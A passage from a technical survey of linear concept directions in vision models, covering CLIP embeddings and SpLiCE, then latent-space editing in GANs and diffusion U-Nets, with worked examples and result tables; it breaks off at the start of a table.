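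Researchers usually measure the gap as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, the definition in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026). Subtracting one image embedding from another cancels any constant offset, but *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference in averages explains most of the gap and not the full mismatch between the two sets. Some of the rest may be random. *COMET* (2026), a study of audio and text embeddings, describes an earlier model in which each matching pair differs by a constant offset plus random noise. Such noise would average out over a large contrast set, but a systematic difference in what the two encoders represent would remain.

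For a simple example, ignore the scaling to length one and suppose that CLIP produces these vectors:

| | Smiling | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Caption | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The third number is a constant offset, so it cancels. The second could be a visual detail that accompanies smiling but that captions never mention, such as narrowed eyes. It remains in the image difference, so the two concept vectors are 45 degrees apart. Subtracting the average image and the average caption beforehand would not change this angle.

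CLIP's training gives little reason for the second number to disappear. Training compares images with captions, and if no caption has a component in some direction, an image's component in that direction affects those comparisons only through the scaling. Consistent with this, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that different versions of CLIP largely agree on the angles between images and texts, but not on the angles between images.

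### Rewriting an image as a list of words

A concept direction measures one property at a time. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, try to describe the whole embedding of an image as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. They list four main conditions under which this would work:

- Each image or text contains only a few of all the possible concepts.
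- CLIP encodes the concepts and ignores incidental matters such as lighting or the choice between synonyms.
- The embedding is a linear function of the concepts.
- The image and text encoders give the same vector for the same content.

Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that these hold exactly. They tested the third by concatenating inputs. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, embedded the result, and looked for the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that was closest to the combined embedding. For texts, they joined two captions.

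| Data | First weight | Second weight | Cosine similarity to the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT-States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The joint embedding is therefore roughly the average of its parts. But at a cosine similarity of 0.76, the weighted sum accounts for only about 58% of the joint embedding's squared length (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Some of that 58% may be unrelated to the contents, because any two photographs have a similarity of about 0.3 in CLIP. The test supports approximate additivity, which also leads to the binding problem.

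The fourth condition fails because of the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then scaling the results back to length one. This brings the average similarity between images and texts, and within each group, to zero. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after some filtering. If *z* is the centred image embedding and the columns of *C* are the centred word embeddings, SpLiCE finds the weights *w* ≥ 0 that minimise

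‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2*λ*‖*w*‖₁

The first term measures the error and the second penalises the total weight, which drives most weights to zero. The experiments typically use between 5 and 20 words per image. The weights cannot be negative because Bhalla and colleagues want to describe what an image contains, and "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also does not place antonyms opposite each other, so subtracting the vector for "old" is not the same as adding the one for "young". Over 71 pairs, the average cosine similarity between a word and its antonym was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, where exact opposites would have −1. Words and their negations with "not" were even closer, at 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

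The word lists can reveal unexpected patterns in a dataset. SpLiCE associated ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures contained purple flowers. Estimates of the loss in accuracy vary. With 20 to 35 words per image, Bhalla and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on the Caltech101 dataset and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, with almost no loss on two others. Losses were far larger in a later comparison, described below, that used a different version of CLIP. The rebuilt embeddings also match the originals poorly, often no better than embeddings built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to content in CLIP's embeddings that isn't about concepts, but the vocabulary may also lack concepts that CLIP represents.

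### Composed concepts in synthetic and natural images

The theory of additive embeddings implies that a reading for "red sphere" should follow from the readings for "red" and "sphere". Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, using images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes. Each image showed a single object with one of three colours and one of three shapes. They averaged the embeddings of all the images with a given property to get its concept vector, as Trager and colleagues had done with captions. They then used a linear model to predict whether an image contained a given combination, based on the image's similarity to the vectors for the parts.

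They scored the predictions by mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every true example of each combination above every other image. Their table gives 1.000 for CLEVR, although the paper's text gives "up to 0.971". For photographs of birds with three colours and three sizes, the score was 0.808. Random vectors scored 0.568 on CLEVR and 0.445 on the birds. CLIP's readings therefore combine almost perfectly for one plain object in an artificial scene, but noticeably less well for photographs. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because a bird's size is hard to judge from a picture and both size and colour depend on the species.

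Colour vectors were nearly at right angles to shape vectors, which agrees with the findings of Uselis and colleagues, but not to one another. Vectors that separated single concepts well did not always combine well. One method that finds concepts without labels distinguished CLEVR images with a concept from those without it with an average score of 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5, but its precision on combinations was only 0.780. Stein and colleagues designed another method to find vectors that combine. It reached 1.000 on CLEVR but 0.648 on the birds, slightly below the 0.663 of ordinary principal component analysis, so success on synthetic scenes is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

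### Telling concepts from noise, and explaining predictions

Methods that search for concepts without a contrast set always return something, and people can easily find a theme in any small set of images. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore first tests whether the embeddings have any preferred directions. Rotating data changes how clusters and streaks are oriented but leaves pure noise looking the same. Zhao and colleagues extract the main directions of variation, scale them to equal variance so that unequal variance alone does not count as structure, and compare the result with copies in which they rotate each image's vector at random. One measure detects distributions with unusually heavy tails. The other finds the rotation that makes the data sparsest, so that each image has large values on a few axes and small values on the rest.

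CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies on both measures, but its embeddings of white-noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81). The embeddings of real photographs therefore have structure that does not come from the encoder alone. This does not show that the preferred directions correspond to human concepts.

Zhao and colleagues use the sparsest rotation to obtain a set of concept directions at right angles to each other. One hand-picked direction clearly represents butterflies feeding on flowers. The best-matching descriptions for another, chosen at random, mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. They interpret it as screws, but long thin objects would fit at least as well. Requiring right angles is also questionable, because Stein and colleagues found that colour directions are not at right angles to one another.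 Still, Zhao and colleagues' directions rebuild the original embeddings much more accurately than SpLiCE does with a similar number of concepts. They also prove that a fixed vocabulary must leave some error if it cannot express the true concepts, which supports the second explanation for SpLiCE's poor match.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, combine a fixed vocabulary with learning. Their method, EZPC, starts with CLIP's embeddings of several thousand phrases such as "has feathers" and adjusts them in training. One part of the training objective keeps each direction close to its phrase, and the other keeps the predictions close to CLIP's. If *v* is the image embedding, *t* the embedding of a class name and *a*₁, *a*₂, … the learned directions, the score for the class is

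(*v* · *a*₁)(*t* · *a*₁) + (*v* · *a*₂)(*t* · *a*₂) + …

A concept contributes strongly when both the image and the class name have a high reading for it, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Ozdemir and colleagues trained the directions on 80% of the classes in each dataset, then had the models choose among all the classes. The table gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on the remaining classes.

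| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | EZPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.389 | 0.682 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.070 | 0.465 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.300 | 0.481 |
| Places365 | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.352 |

EZPC loses about one point on four datasets and five on the largest. SpLiCE loses much more here than in its own paper, which used another version of CLIP and mostly other datasets. Its very poor result on bird species is unsurprising, since few species names are among the common words and phrases that make up its vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem with ImageNet's animals, and adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably.

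The explanations are faithful by construction, as Ozdemir and colleagues say, but only to EZPC's score, which approximates CLIP's. They don't explain how the encoder arrived at the embedding. Some also describe the class instead of the picture. For an image of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. For the cardinal, a red bird, they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Giving more weight to matching CLIP's predictions improved accuracy but brought in more unrelated concepts, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the directions still match their labels.

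### Removing a concept from CLIP

Removing a direction that measures a social attribute such as sex from CLIP's embeddings might reduce bias in image search or classification. Bhalla and colleagues tried this kind of removal on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but they removed information about glasses and aimed to keep information about sex. They set SpLiCE's weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and rebuilt the embeddings. When CLIP classified the rebuilt embeddings by comparing them with captions, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, and accuracy for sex fell from 97% to 96%. With a linear classifier trained on the word weights, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for sex.

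The removal is therefore selective but probably incomplete, since guessing would give 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Other words can still carry the information, and a new classifier trained after the removal might recover more of it than the existing one edited in the experiment. This would matter a great deal for a social attribute such as sex, because hair, clothing and make-up all give clues to it.

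The gain in fairness is easier to measure on Waterbirds, where the unwanted attribute is the background. Bhalla and colleagues removed words such as "forest" and "bamboo", which raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 60%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by one point to 97%, so most of the disparity remained. Zhao and colleagues removed the background directions that their own method found. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%.

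The results on CelebA are much weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points. Rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything had already raised worst-group accuracy to 74.9%, so the removal added only 0.2 points. A forest background is easier to separate from a bird than one facial attribute is from the others.

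### Information that is available but unused

A successful reading shows that information is linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can recover it, but even this conclusion depends on the test data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment on text in which the network's representation did not contain the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's task, a linear classifier trained to detect it scored about 50%, which is chance. When the concept was correlated with the task in the data, the classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation, although the representation still did not contain the concept. Testing on new examples with the same correlation does not expose the error.

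Information present in an embedding may have no effect on the output. In the example of smiling faces, a classifier trained on the image embeddings could detect a smile with perfect accuracy from the second number alone. Every caption has a zero in that position, so the number contributes nothing to the match between an image and a caption. Removing it would prevent the classifier from detecting smiles this way, but would not change which caption fits the image best.

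TCAV avoids this problem because it measures how the class score responds to the concept direction. But it measures the response only to an infinitesimal step, and the later layers may respond quite differently to a vector large enough to visibly change an image.

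## Editing experiments in GAN latent spaces

With a GAN, researchers can test the whole path along a direction by moving a latent vector any distance and looking at the resulting picture. They did much of this work between 2019 and 2021, mostly on faces, and partly for a practical reason. The survey *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that training a separate editing network for high-resolution faces is very expensive, whereas moving a vector inside an existing generator requires no new network.

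### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. They began with PGGAN, a generator that turns a latent vector of 512 numbers, or latent code, into a celebrity-like face. They looked for five attributes: pose, smile, age, sex and eyeglasses. For age, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 500,000 random latent codes and generate a face from each. The sample is this large partly because PGGAN rarely draws glasses.
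2. Score each face for age with an image classifier trained on labelled photographs.
3. Keep the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. The classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people.
4. Train a linear support vector machine on 70% of these codes. This is a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The age direction *n* is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary.
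5. Edit any face by moving its code, *z′ = z + αn*, and running the generator again.

The direction is therefore a classifier's weight vector, which can point away from the concept, as Pahde and colleagues found in image classifiers. This risk is smaller here because PGGAN's codes come from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. If an attribute depended only on which side of a flat boundary a code lay, the mean-difference vector would point exactly along *n*, the perpendicular to that boundary.

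Shen and colleagues tested each boundary on the 6,000 confident codes they had held out, then on the 480,000 codes they had not selected.

| Test codes | Pose | Smile | Age | Sex | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, held out | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All unselected codes | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The 2019 paper calls the second group the "entire set", but *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the extended version by Shen, Yang and colleagues, clarifies that this group excludes the 20,000 confident codes. Including them would raise the figure for age by only about one point.

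The confident codes are the top and bottom 2% of the sample, so for age the test compares only the youngest-looking and oldest-looking faces. High accuracy shows that these extremes lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, but it is weak evidence of how well the boundary separates the faces in between. For age, the boundary puts about a quarter of the remaining codes on the wrong side. Shen and colleagues suggest that the image classifier may have mislabelled ambiguous faces, but the true boundary could also be curved, and these figures fit both explanations. The eyeglasses result is particularly hard to interpret because, if few of the faces have glasses, always answering "no glasses" would also be right most of the time.

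The region near the boundary matters because most codes lie there and because an edit that turns a young face into an old one must cross it. A random code's signed distance from a flat boundary through the centre of the distribution follows a standard normal curve, so about two-thirds of codes lie within 1 unit of the boundary and fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 units away.

The edits nevertheless worked well over moderate distances. Faces turned gradually from left to right, although the support vector machine was trained only to separate "left" from "right", and the generator produced profile views that were scarce in its training data. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a "quality" direction that corrected some of the faults. But when they moved a code too far along the direction for sex, the face no longer looked like the same person.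 They put the limit at about 5 units and acknowledge that the linear assumption may fail over long distances.

### Entangled attributes

In the 2020 tests, moving a PGGAN latent code towards "old" raised the classifier's age score by 0.50 on average, but it also raised the male score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. The effects were asymmetrical, since adding glasses raised the age score considerably. The classifier that scored the edits had also supplied the original labels, so any feature it confuses with age could have gone unnoticed.

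The directions for pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to all the others, but those for age, sex and glasses were not perpendicular to one another. Their cosine similarities were 0.49 for age and sex, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for sex and glasses. Across the generated faces, the attribute scores for the same pairs had similar correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. The training photographs showed much the same pattern, with older men more likely to wear glasses.

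This agreement follows mathematically when latent codes have a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, because the correlation between the readings *n*₁ · *z* and *n*₂ · *z* then equals the cosine of the angle between *n*₁ and *n*₂. If older people wear glasses more often in the training data, and the generator reproduces this correlation using linear readings, the two directions cannot be perpendicular. The entanglement can therefore arise even when the contrast set is well chosen.

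Shen and colleagues' remedy, called conditional manipulation, is to subtract from one direction its projection onto another:

*p* = *n*₁ − (*n*₁ · *n*₂) *n*₂

Suppose the glasses direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.5, 0.866). Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.5. Subtracting half the glasses direction from the age direction gives *p* = (0, 0.866), which is perpendicular to the glasses direction but shorter than the original age direction.

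| Movement | Change in age reading | Change in glasses reading | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original age direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Corrected direction *p* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.87 |
| *p* scaled to length one | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| *p* scaled for the full age change | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |

The correction therefore reduces the ageing effect per unit of distance by 13%, so the code has to move about 15% further for the same effect. At a cosine of 0.9, it would have to move 2.3 times as far, which could easily take it into the region where faces lose their identity. The subtraction also removes any part of ageing that moves the code towards glasses, even if an old face would look less natural without it.

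In Shen and colleagues' examples, the corrected age direction made people older without changing their sex, and a direction corrected for both age and sex added glasses without changing either. In another edit, which held age and glasses fixed, the hair blended into the background. Keeping the glasses reading constant preserves only what that reading measures, so other visible features can still change.

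### The intermediate space of StyleGAN

PGGAN takes a latent code from a Gaussian space called Z and feeds it only into its first layer. StyleGAN, a later generator, uses a small network to map the code from Z to an intermediate space called W. It then feeds the resulting vector into every layer of the image network, where the vector controls the strength of different visual features.

Codes in Z must follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the training photographs look like. If the photographs contain almost no children with beards, the generator must still assign an image to every region of Z, which can distort the arrangement of the attributes. The distribution of codes in W is instead learned during training. Shen and colleagues found that attributes were easier to separate in W than in Z, and that long-distance edits worked better in W. They also used a face recognition network to measure,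 on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an edit changed a person's identity. Changing age in StyleGAN gave a score of 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W. Changing sex gave 0.51 in Z and 0.40 in W.

In W, the age edit raised the score for male by only 0.03 but the score for glasses by 0.20. Conditional manipulation could not fix this, because the age and glasses directions were already almost perpendicular, leaving almost nothing to subtract. Shen and colleagues describe the age direction in W as including glasses. Projections onto perpendicular directions in W can still be correlated, because W's distribution need not have the same spread in every direction. In Z, where the two directions were not perpendicular, the subtraction separated age from glasses.

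With StyleGAN, one can also narrow an edit by changing the code for only some layers. Applying the pose edit to all 18 layers raised the pose score by 0.51, while applying it to only the first two raised it by 0.42. For sex, editing only the third and fourth layers raised the score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all layers. Editing the last ten layers had almost no effect on any of the five attributes.

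### Other ways to supply the contrast

InterFaceGAN can find only the attributes for which someone has a classifier. For simple changes such as zooming, image-editing software can supply the contrasting images instead. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) generated an image *G*(*z*), then zoomed, shifted or recoloured it with such software. They trained a vector *w* so that *G*(*z + αw*) matched the edited image as closely as possible for many values of *z* and *α*. The edited images served as targets, so no labels were needed. They did this mainly with BigGAN, a generator that draws 1,000 categories of object, and one shared vector per operation worked across many categories. The generator also filled in suitable surroundings, adding sky above a daisy when it moved down and grass below it when it moved up.

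Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for directions without specifying any concept, by sampling many codes in W and applying principal component analysis to them. People named the directions afterwards by looking at the edits. In the generators tested, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to the first 20 components, and later components changed appearance and detail. The second component for faces mixed head rotation with sex, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a much purer rotation. BigGAN has no W, so Härkönen and colleagues analysed activations in an early layer and used regression to find the corresponding directions in Z.

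Härkönen and colleagues searched by hand for components that matched the edits of supervised methods, then compared the results by eye. They call their edits "remarkably close" to the supervised ones, though slightly more entangled. This suggests that some attributes people care about are also major sources of variation in the latent space, but GANSpace could easily miss an attribute that varies little. In *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (2021), Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues analysed the channels, height and width of the activations separately, then combined the resulting components. This produced changes, such as a thicker forehead, that they consider impossible with GANSpace. They call these combinations non-linear, but each edit still adds the same vector to every latent code.

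*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduced SeFa, which doesn't require any sample images either. If a generator's first step multiplies the code by a matrix *A*, moving the code along *n* changes the output of that step by *An*. SeFa finds the directions that change it most by calculating the leading eigenvectors of *AᵀA*. *OptGAN* (2022) describes this as roughly principal component analysis of the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace analyses its codes. SeFa also yields interpretable directions, but someone still has to look at the images to identify what each one changes, and a direction with a large effect on the first layer may not correspond to a single human concept.

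Some researchers searched StyleGAN's style space instead of W. This space consists of the numbers that StyleGAN computes from W at each layer, each of which controls one channel of the image network. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) finds channels that affect a particular part of the picture, so the contrast comes from where in the image a change appears. It reports that editing these single channels changed other attributes significantly less than editing in W. These concept directions are unusually simple because all but one of their coordinates are zero, but they are available only for properties that have their own channel.

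*StyleCLIP* (2021) gets the contrast from text. A user supplies a neutral description and a target description, such as "a face" and "a smiling face". StyleCLIP subtracts the neutral text's CLIP embedding from the target's, averaging over many phrasings, and then converts this text vector into a vector in the style space. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) describes this conversion. For each channel, StyleCLIP raises and lowers the value in 100 images and averages the difference between the CLIP embeddings of the two versions. The dot product of this image difference with the text difference determines how much to change the channel.

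Each subtraction uses only one kind of input, so the constant part of the modality gap cancels. A threshold removes channels that match only weakly. Raising it makes the edit more selective but reduces its visible effect, much as conditional manipulation does. *StyleCLIP* also tested a network that chooses a separate edit for each image. For a given description, the network's edits tended to point in similar directions, which is some evidence that one shared vector is a reasonable approximation.

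### Limits set by the training data

Jahanian and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength eventually stopped working. Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it only up to a point, and they could not rotate a pizza at all. Other images became unrealistic. They could move the most common position of the object's centre from the middle of the picture to positions between 0.3 and 0.7 of its width or height, but vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels damaged the images.

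The same vector also had different effects on different objects. A vector for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow, and a vector that turned red sports cars blue could not do the same for fire engines. Jahanian and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which sports cars have many colours but fire engines are nearly always red. They found that how far a vector could change a property correlated with how much that property varied in the training data. Training a generator with edited copies of the images added to its data also increased the range of possible changes, which supports this explanation more directly.

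GANSpace reported similar examples. A direction for wrinkles in faces aged adults but had no significant effect on children, and directions for make-up and lipstick had little or no effect on men. Making a car look sportier also changed the background to an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this reflects how marketing photographs show cars. A straight direction may therefore describe well how a property varies in the training data without letting a user change that property independently of everything else.

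### Straight and curved paths

Jahanian and colleagues also trained non-linear paths, in which each step depends on the current position, and found straight paths just as effective. Their edits were mostly simple changes of camera position and colour. *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of attributes and reached a different conclusion.

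They treated an edit as motion through W. With an ordinary concept direction, the velocity is the same everywhere, *dw/dt = n*. In their method, it depends on the current code:

*dw/dt* = *f*(*w*) / ‖*f*(*w*)‖

Here *f* is a small neural network, which makes this a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). Dividing by the length keeps the speed at 1. Khrulkov and colleagues trained *f* to change one attribute while keeping the others fixed, as judged by an image classifier. They also trained a constant velocity with the same objective. This control is needed because InterFaceGAN finds its direction differently, so a comparison with InterFaceGAN alone could not separate the benefit of a flexible path from the benefit of better training.

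The first tests used StyleGAN2 models trained on two sets of computer-generated images. One set showed a robot arm and had seven varying properties, while the other was more realistic and had nine. The image classifiers were more than 99% accurate on every property, which made unwanted changes easy to detect. For each method, Khrulkov and colleagues plotted how often the edit reached its target against how much the other properties changed. The neural ODEs gave a reasonable balance between the two for every property. Straight paths either failed for some starting images or caused more unwanted changes.

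For photographs of faces and outdoor scenes, Khrulkov and colleagues asked 21 people to compare pairs of edits. The edits covered 13 face attributes and 32 scene attributes, and people gave about 1,000 responses for each dataset. The table shows the neural ODE's lead in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred the straight path.

| Images | Straight path used for comparison | Better change of attribute | Better preservation of the original |
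|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 |
| Faces | Trained constant velocity | +10 | +5 |
| Scenes | InterFaceGAN | +47 | −20 |
| Scenes | Trained constant velocity | +48 | +31 |

On faces, the curved path's lead in changing the attribute falls from 34 points over InterFaceGAN to 10 over a straight path trained the same way. Much of InterFaceGAN's disadvantage there probably comes from its choice of vector. On scenes, the lead does not shrink, so the limitation there seems to be the fixed direction itself. InterFaceGAN preserved the original scenes better, but only because it often made no visible change. Khrulkov and colleagues also tried conditional manipulation on the photographs but left it out because its results were not competitive.

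Small, local changes such as smiling or bushier eyebrows worked about as well with InterFaceGAN as with the neural ODE. Wavy and grey hair benefited more from the neural ODE's flexible path. In scenes, straight paths towards "lush vegetation" mostly made existing surfaces greener, while the neural ODE added trees and grass. Khrulkov and colleagues conclude that attributes involving a global change of content need non-linear edits. They also found a rank correlation of about 0.41 between the estimated complexity of each face attribute's learned path and the raters' preferences, which is weak evidence with so few attributes.

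When velocity depends on position, each path can bend, but different images can also move in different directions. The improvement therefore shows that one constant vector is not always enough, but not that any individual image needs a curved path. Tests on diffusion transformers raise the same issue. The study also does not test traversability, because the training objective rewards reaching the target value and leaving the other attributes unchanged, but not passing through natural intermediate states.

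These results are now mainly of historical interest for image editing, but GAN directions remain useful for producing varied training images. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) presents GANSpace as a way to control that variety. Vali and Bäckström (2024) note in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* that methods for editing real photographs with GANs still rely mainly on InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, while newer editing research uses diffusion models, where vectors can also be added in h-space.

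## Editing experiments in the middle layer of diffusion U-Nets

A GAN turns one latent code into a picture in a single pass, so it is obvious which vector to edit. A diffusion model runs the same network up to a thousand times, and each run has its own activations. The nearest equivalent of a latent code is the starting noise, which fully determines the picture under a deterministic sampling procedure called DDIM. Running DDIM backwards recovers the noise for a real photograph almost exactly, which is much harder with a GAN. But the noise contains as many numbers as the picture and is a poor place to look for concept directions. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, note that optimising the noise to fit a text description distorts the image or makes the wrong change. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable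 Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, needed more than 200 labelled examples to find a smile direction in the noise, but only a few in the U-Net's narrowest layer.

The middle layer, called the h-space, is much smaller than the picture. In the face model that Haas and colleagues used, a picture consists of 196,608 numbers and the middle layer of 32,768, arranged as 512 channels of 8 by 8. Skip connections carry activations from the compressing half of a U-Net directly to the expanding half, bypassing the middle layer. Kwon and colleagues trained edits at other layers for comparison. Edits at the first six layers hardly changed the picture, those at the two layers next to the middle layer worked but were difficult to tune, and those at later layers caused severe artifacts. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) offers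 a partial explanation by proving that downsampling shrinks random noise, but states that this does not prove that meaning is concentrated in the middle layer.

### Asyrp: shifting half of the denoising step

Kwon and colleagues' method is called Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. Let *x*ₜ be the noisy image at step *t*, counting down from 1,000 to 0, and let *ε*ₜ be the noise that the network predicts. The number *α*ₜ rises from near 0 to 1 as the image becomes cleaner. The sampler first estimates the finished picture by removing the predicted noise:

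*P*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *α*ₜ) *ε*ₜ) / √*α*ₜ

It then puts back slightly less noise than before, *D*ₜ = √(1 − *α*ₜ₋₁) *ε*ₜ, which Kwon and colleagues describe as the direction pointing to *x*ₜ. The next image is

*x*ₜ₋₁ = √*α*ₜ₋₁ *P*ₜ + *D*ₜ

Suppose an edit adds *δ* to the predicted noise. The first term falls and the second rises by almost the same amount. If *α*ₜ = 0.5 and *α*ₜ₋₁ = 0.505, for example, the first term changes by −0.711*δ* and the second by +0.704*δ*, leaving only −0.007*δ*. Asyrp avoids this cancellation by running the network twice at each step, with and without a shift Δ*h*ₜ in h-space, and using the shifted prediction only for the clean picture:

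*x*ₜ₋₁ = √*α*ₜ₋₁ *P*ₜ(*ε*(*x*ₜ | Δ*h*ₜ)) + *D*ₜ(*ε*(*x*ₜ))

Kwon and colleagues conclude that shifting both terms has a negligible effect, which is true of a single step. But the network's noise prediction itself enters the next image with a coefficient of only −0.007, and the model builds the whole picture from such small contributions, so a shift that points the same way for hundreds of steps can add up. Haas and colleagues shifted both terms and got very similar edits once they adjusted the steering strength, so shifting only one term amplifies an edit but is not necessary for it. Their version needs only one run of the network per step.

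Asyrp applies the shift only in the early steps, when denoising determines the general content of the picture. For a smile, the editing interval runs from step 1,000 to step 513. Ordinary denoising follows until step 167, and the remaining steps include some random noise to improve fine detail. Kwon and colleagues end the editing interval when the model's estimate of the clean picture is close to the original, at a perceptual distance of 0.33. Bigger changes get longer intervals, ending at step 446 for a Pixar-style face and step 321 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo.

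In Asyrp, Kwon and colleagues train a small network to produce the shift. The contrast comes from two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". The network learns to move the picture's CLIP embedding in the same direction as the change of text, with a penalty for altering the picture too much. Training takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The network receives the current activation and the step number, so it can produce a different shift for each image. Standard Asyrp therefore does not steer with one constant vector, such as a mean difference.

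### The properties claimed for h-space

Kwon and colleagues tested constant vectors separately. They optimised a smile shift for a single photograph and applied it to others, where it also made the faces smile. When they optimised the shift in the predicted noise instead, it distorted the other photographs. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same results as using the shift computed for each image. Also averaging over the denoising steps gave almost the same results too, although it sometimes caused slight differences in the hair.

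They also scaled the smile shift, and the expression changed gradually. A negative strength removed the smile, although they had trained only with positive ones. Combining shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces with all the intended changes, as one would expect if the directions were additive. *asyrp extension*, a replication project, also obtained gradual changes for strengths between −1 and 1, though it could not reproduce the original paper's CLIP scores.

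Another claim is that h-space tolerates random changes. Adding random vectors as long as the smile shift changed faces only slightly and kept them realistic, and vectors three times as long produced more varied but still realistic faces. Haas and colleagues, however, found that larger moves in random directions quickly degraded their images.

The evidence for all these properties is mainly example pictures. The tests didn't measure how much of an attribute was present at each edit strength, so they support traversability only informally. The numerical results are for the shifts produced by the small network. Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary face edits, 76.8% for churches, and 63.1% for faces unlike any in the training data, such as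 Neanderthals.

Asyrp also scored higher than DiffusionCLIP on directional CLIP similarity, which measures whether the picture changed in the direction of the text. For smiling, the scores were 0.921 and 0.813. This test favours Asyrp, because its training maximises the same quantity. DiffusionCLIP usually kept the parts of a face in place better. On Pixar-style faces, it scored 89.9% on this measure and Asyrp scored 76.5%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap to desirable changes of shape, which is plausible for a cartoon face but makes the measure hard to interpret.

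### Mean differences and principal components

Haas and colleagues generated faces with a diffusion model trained on celebrity photographs and, as InterFaceGAN does, contrasted the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They returned to the simpler method of taking the mean difference between the two groups instead of training a boundary. They computed a separate vector for each denoising step and added it at that step. The resulting directions changed pose, smile, age, sex and glasses, and could be combined.

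The directions were badly entangled. Haas and colleagues edited ten batches of 100 faces and used CLIP to score five attributes before and after each edit. They then applied conditional manipulation, the projection method from GAN editing, to remove the other four directions from each vector. The table gives the average change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any other attribute.

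| Edit | Intended, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended, corrected | Largest side effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
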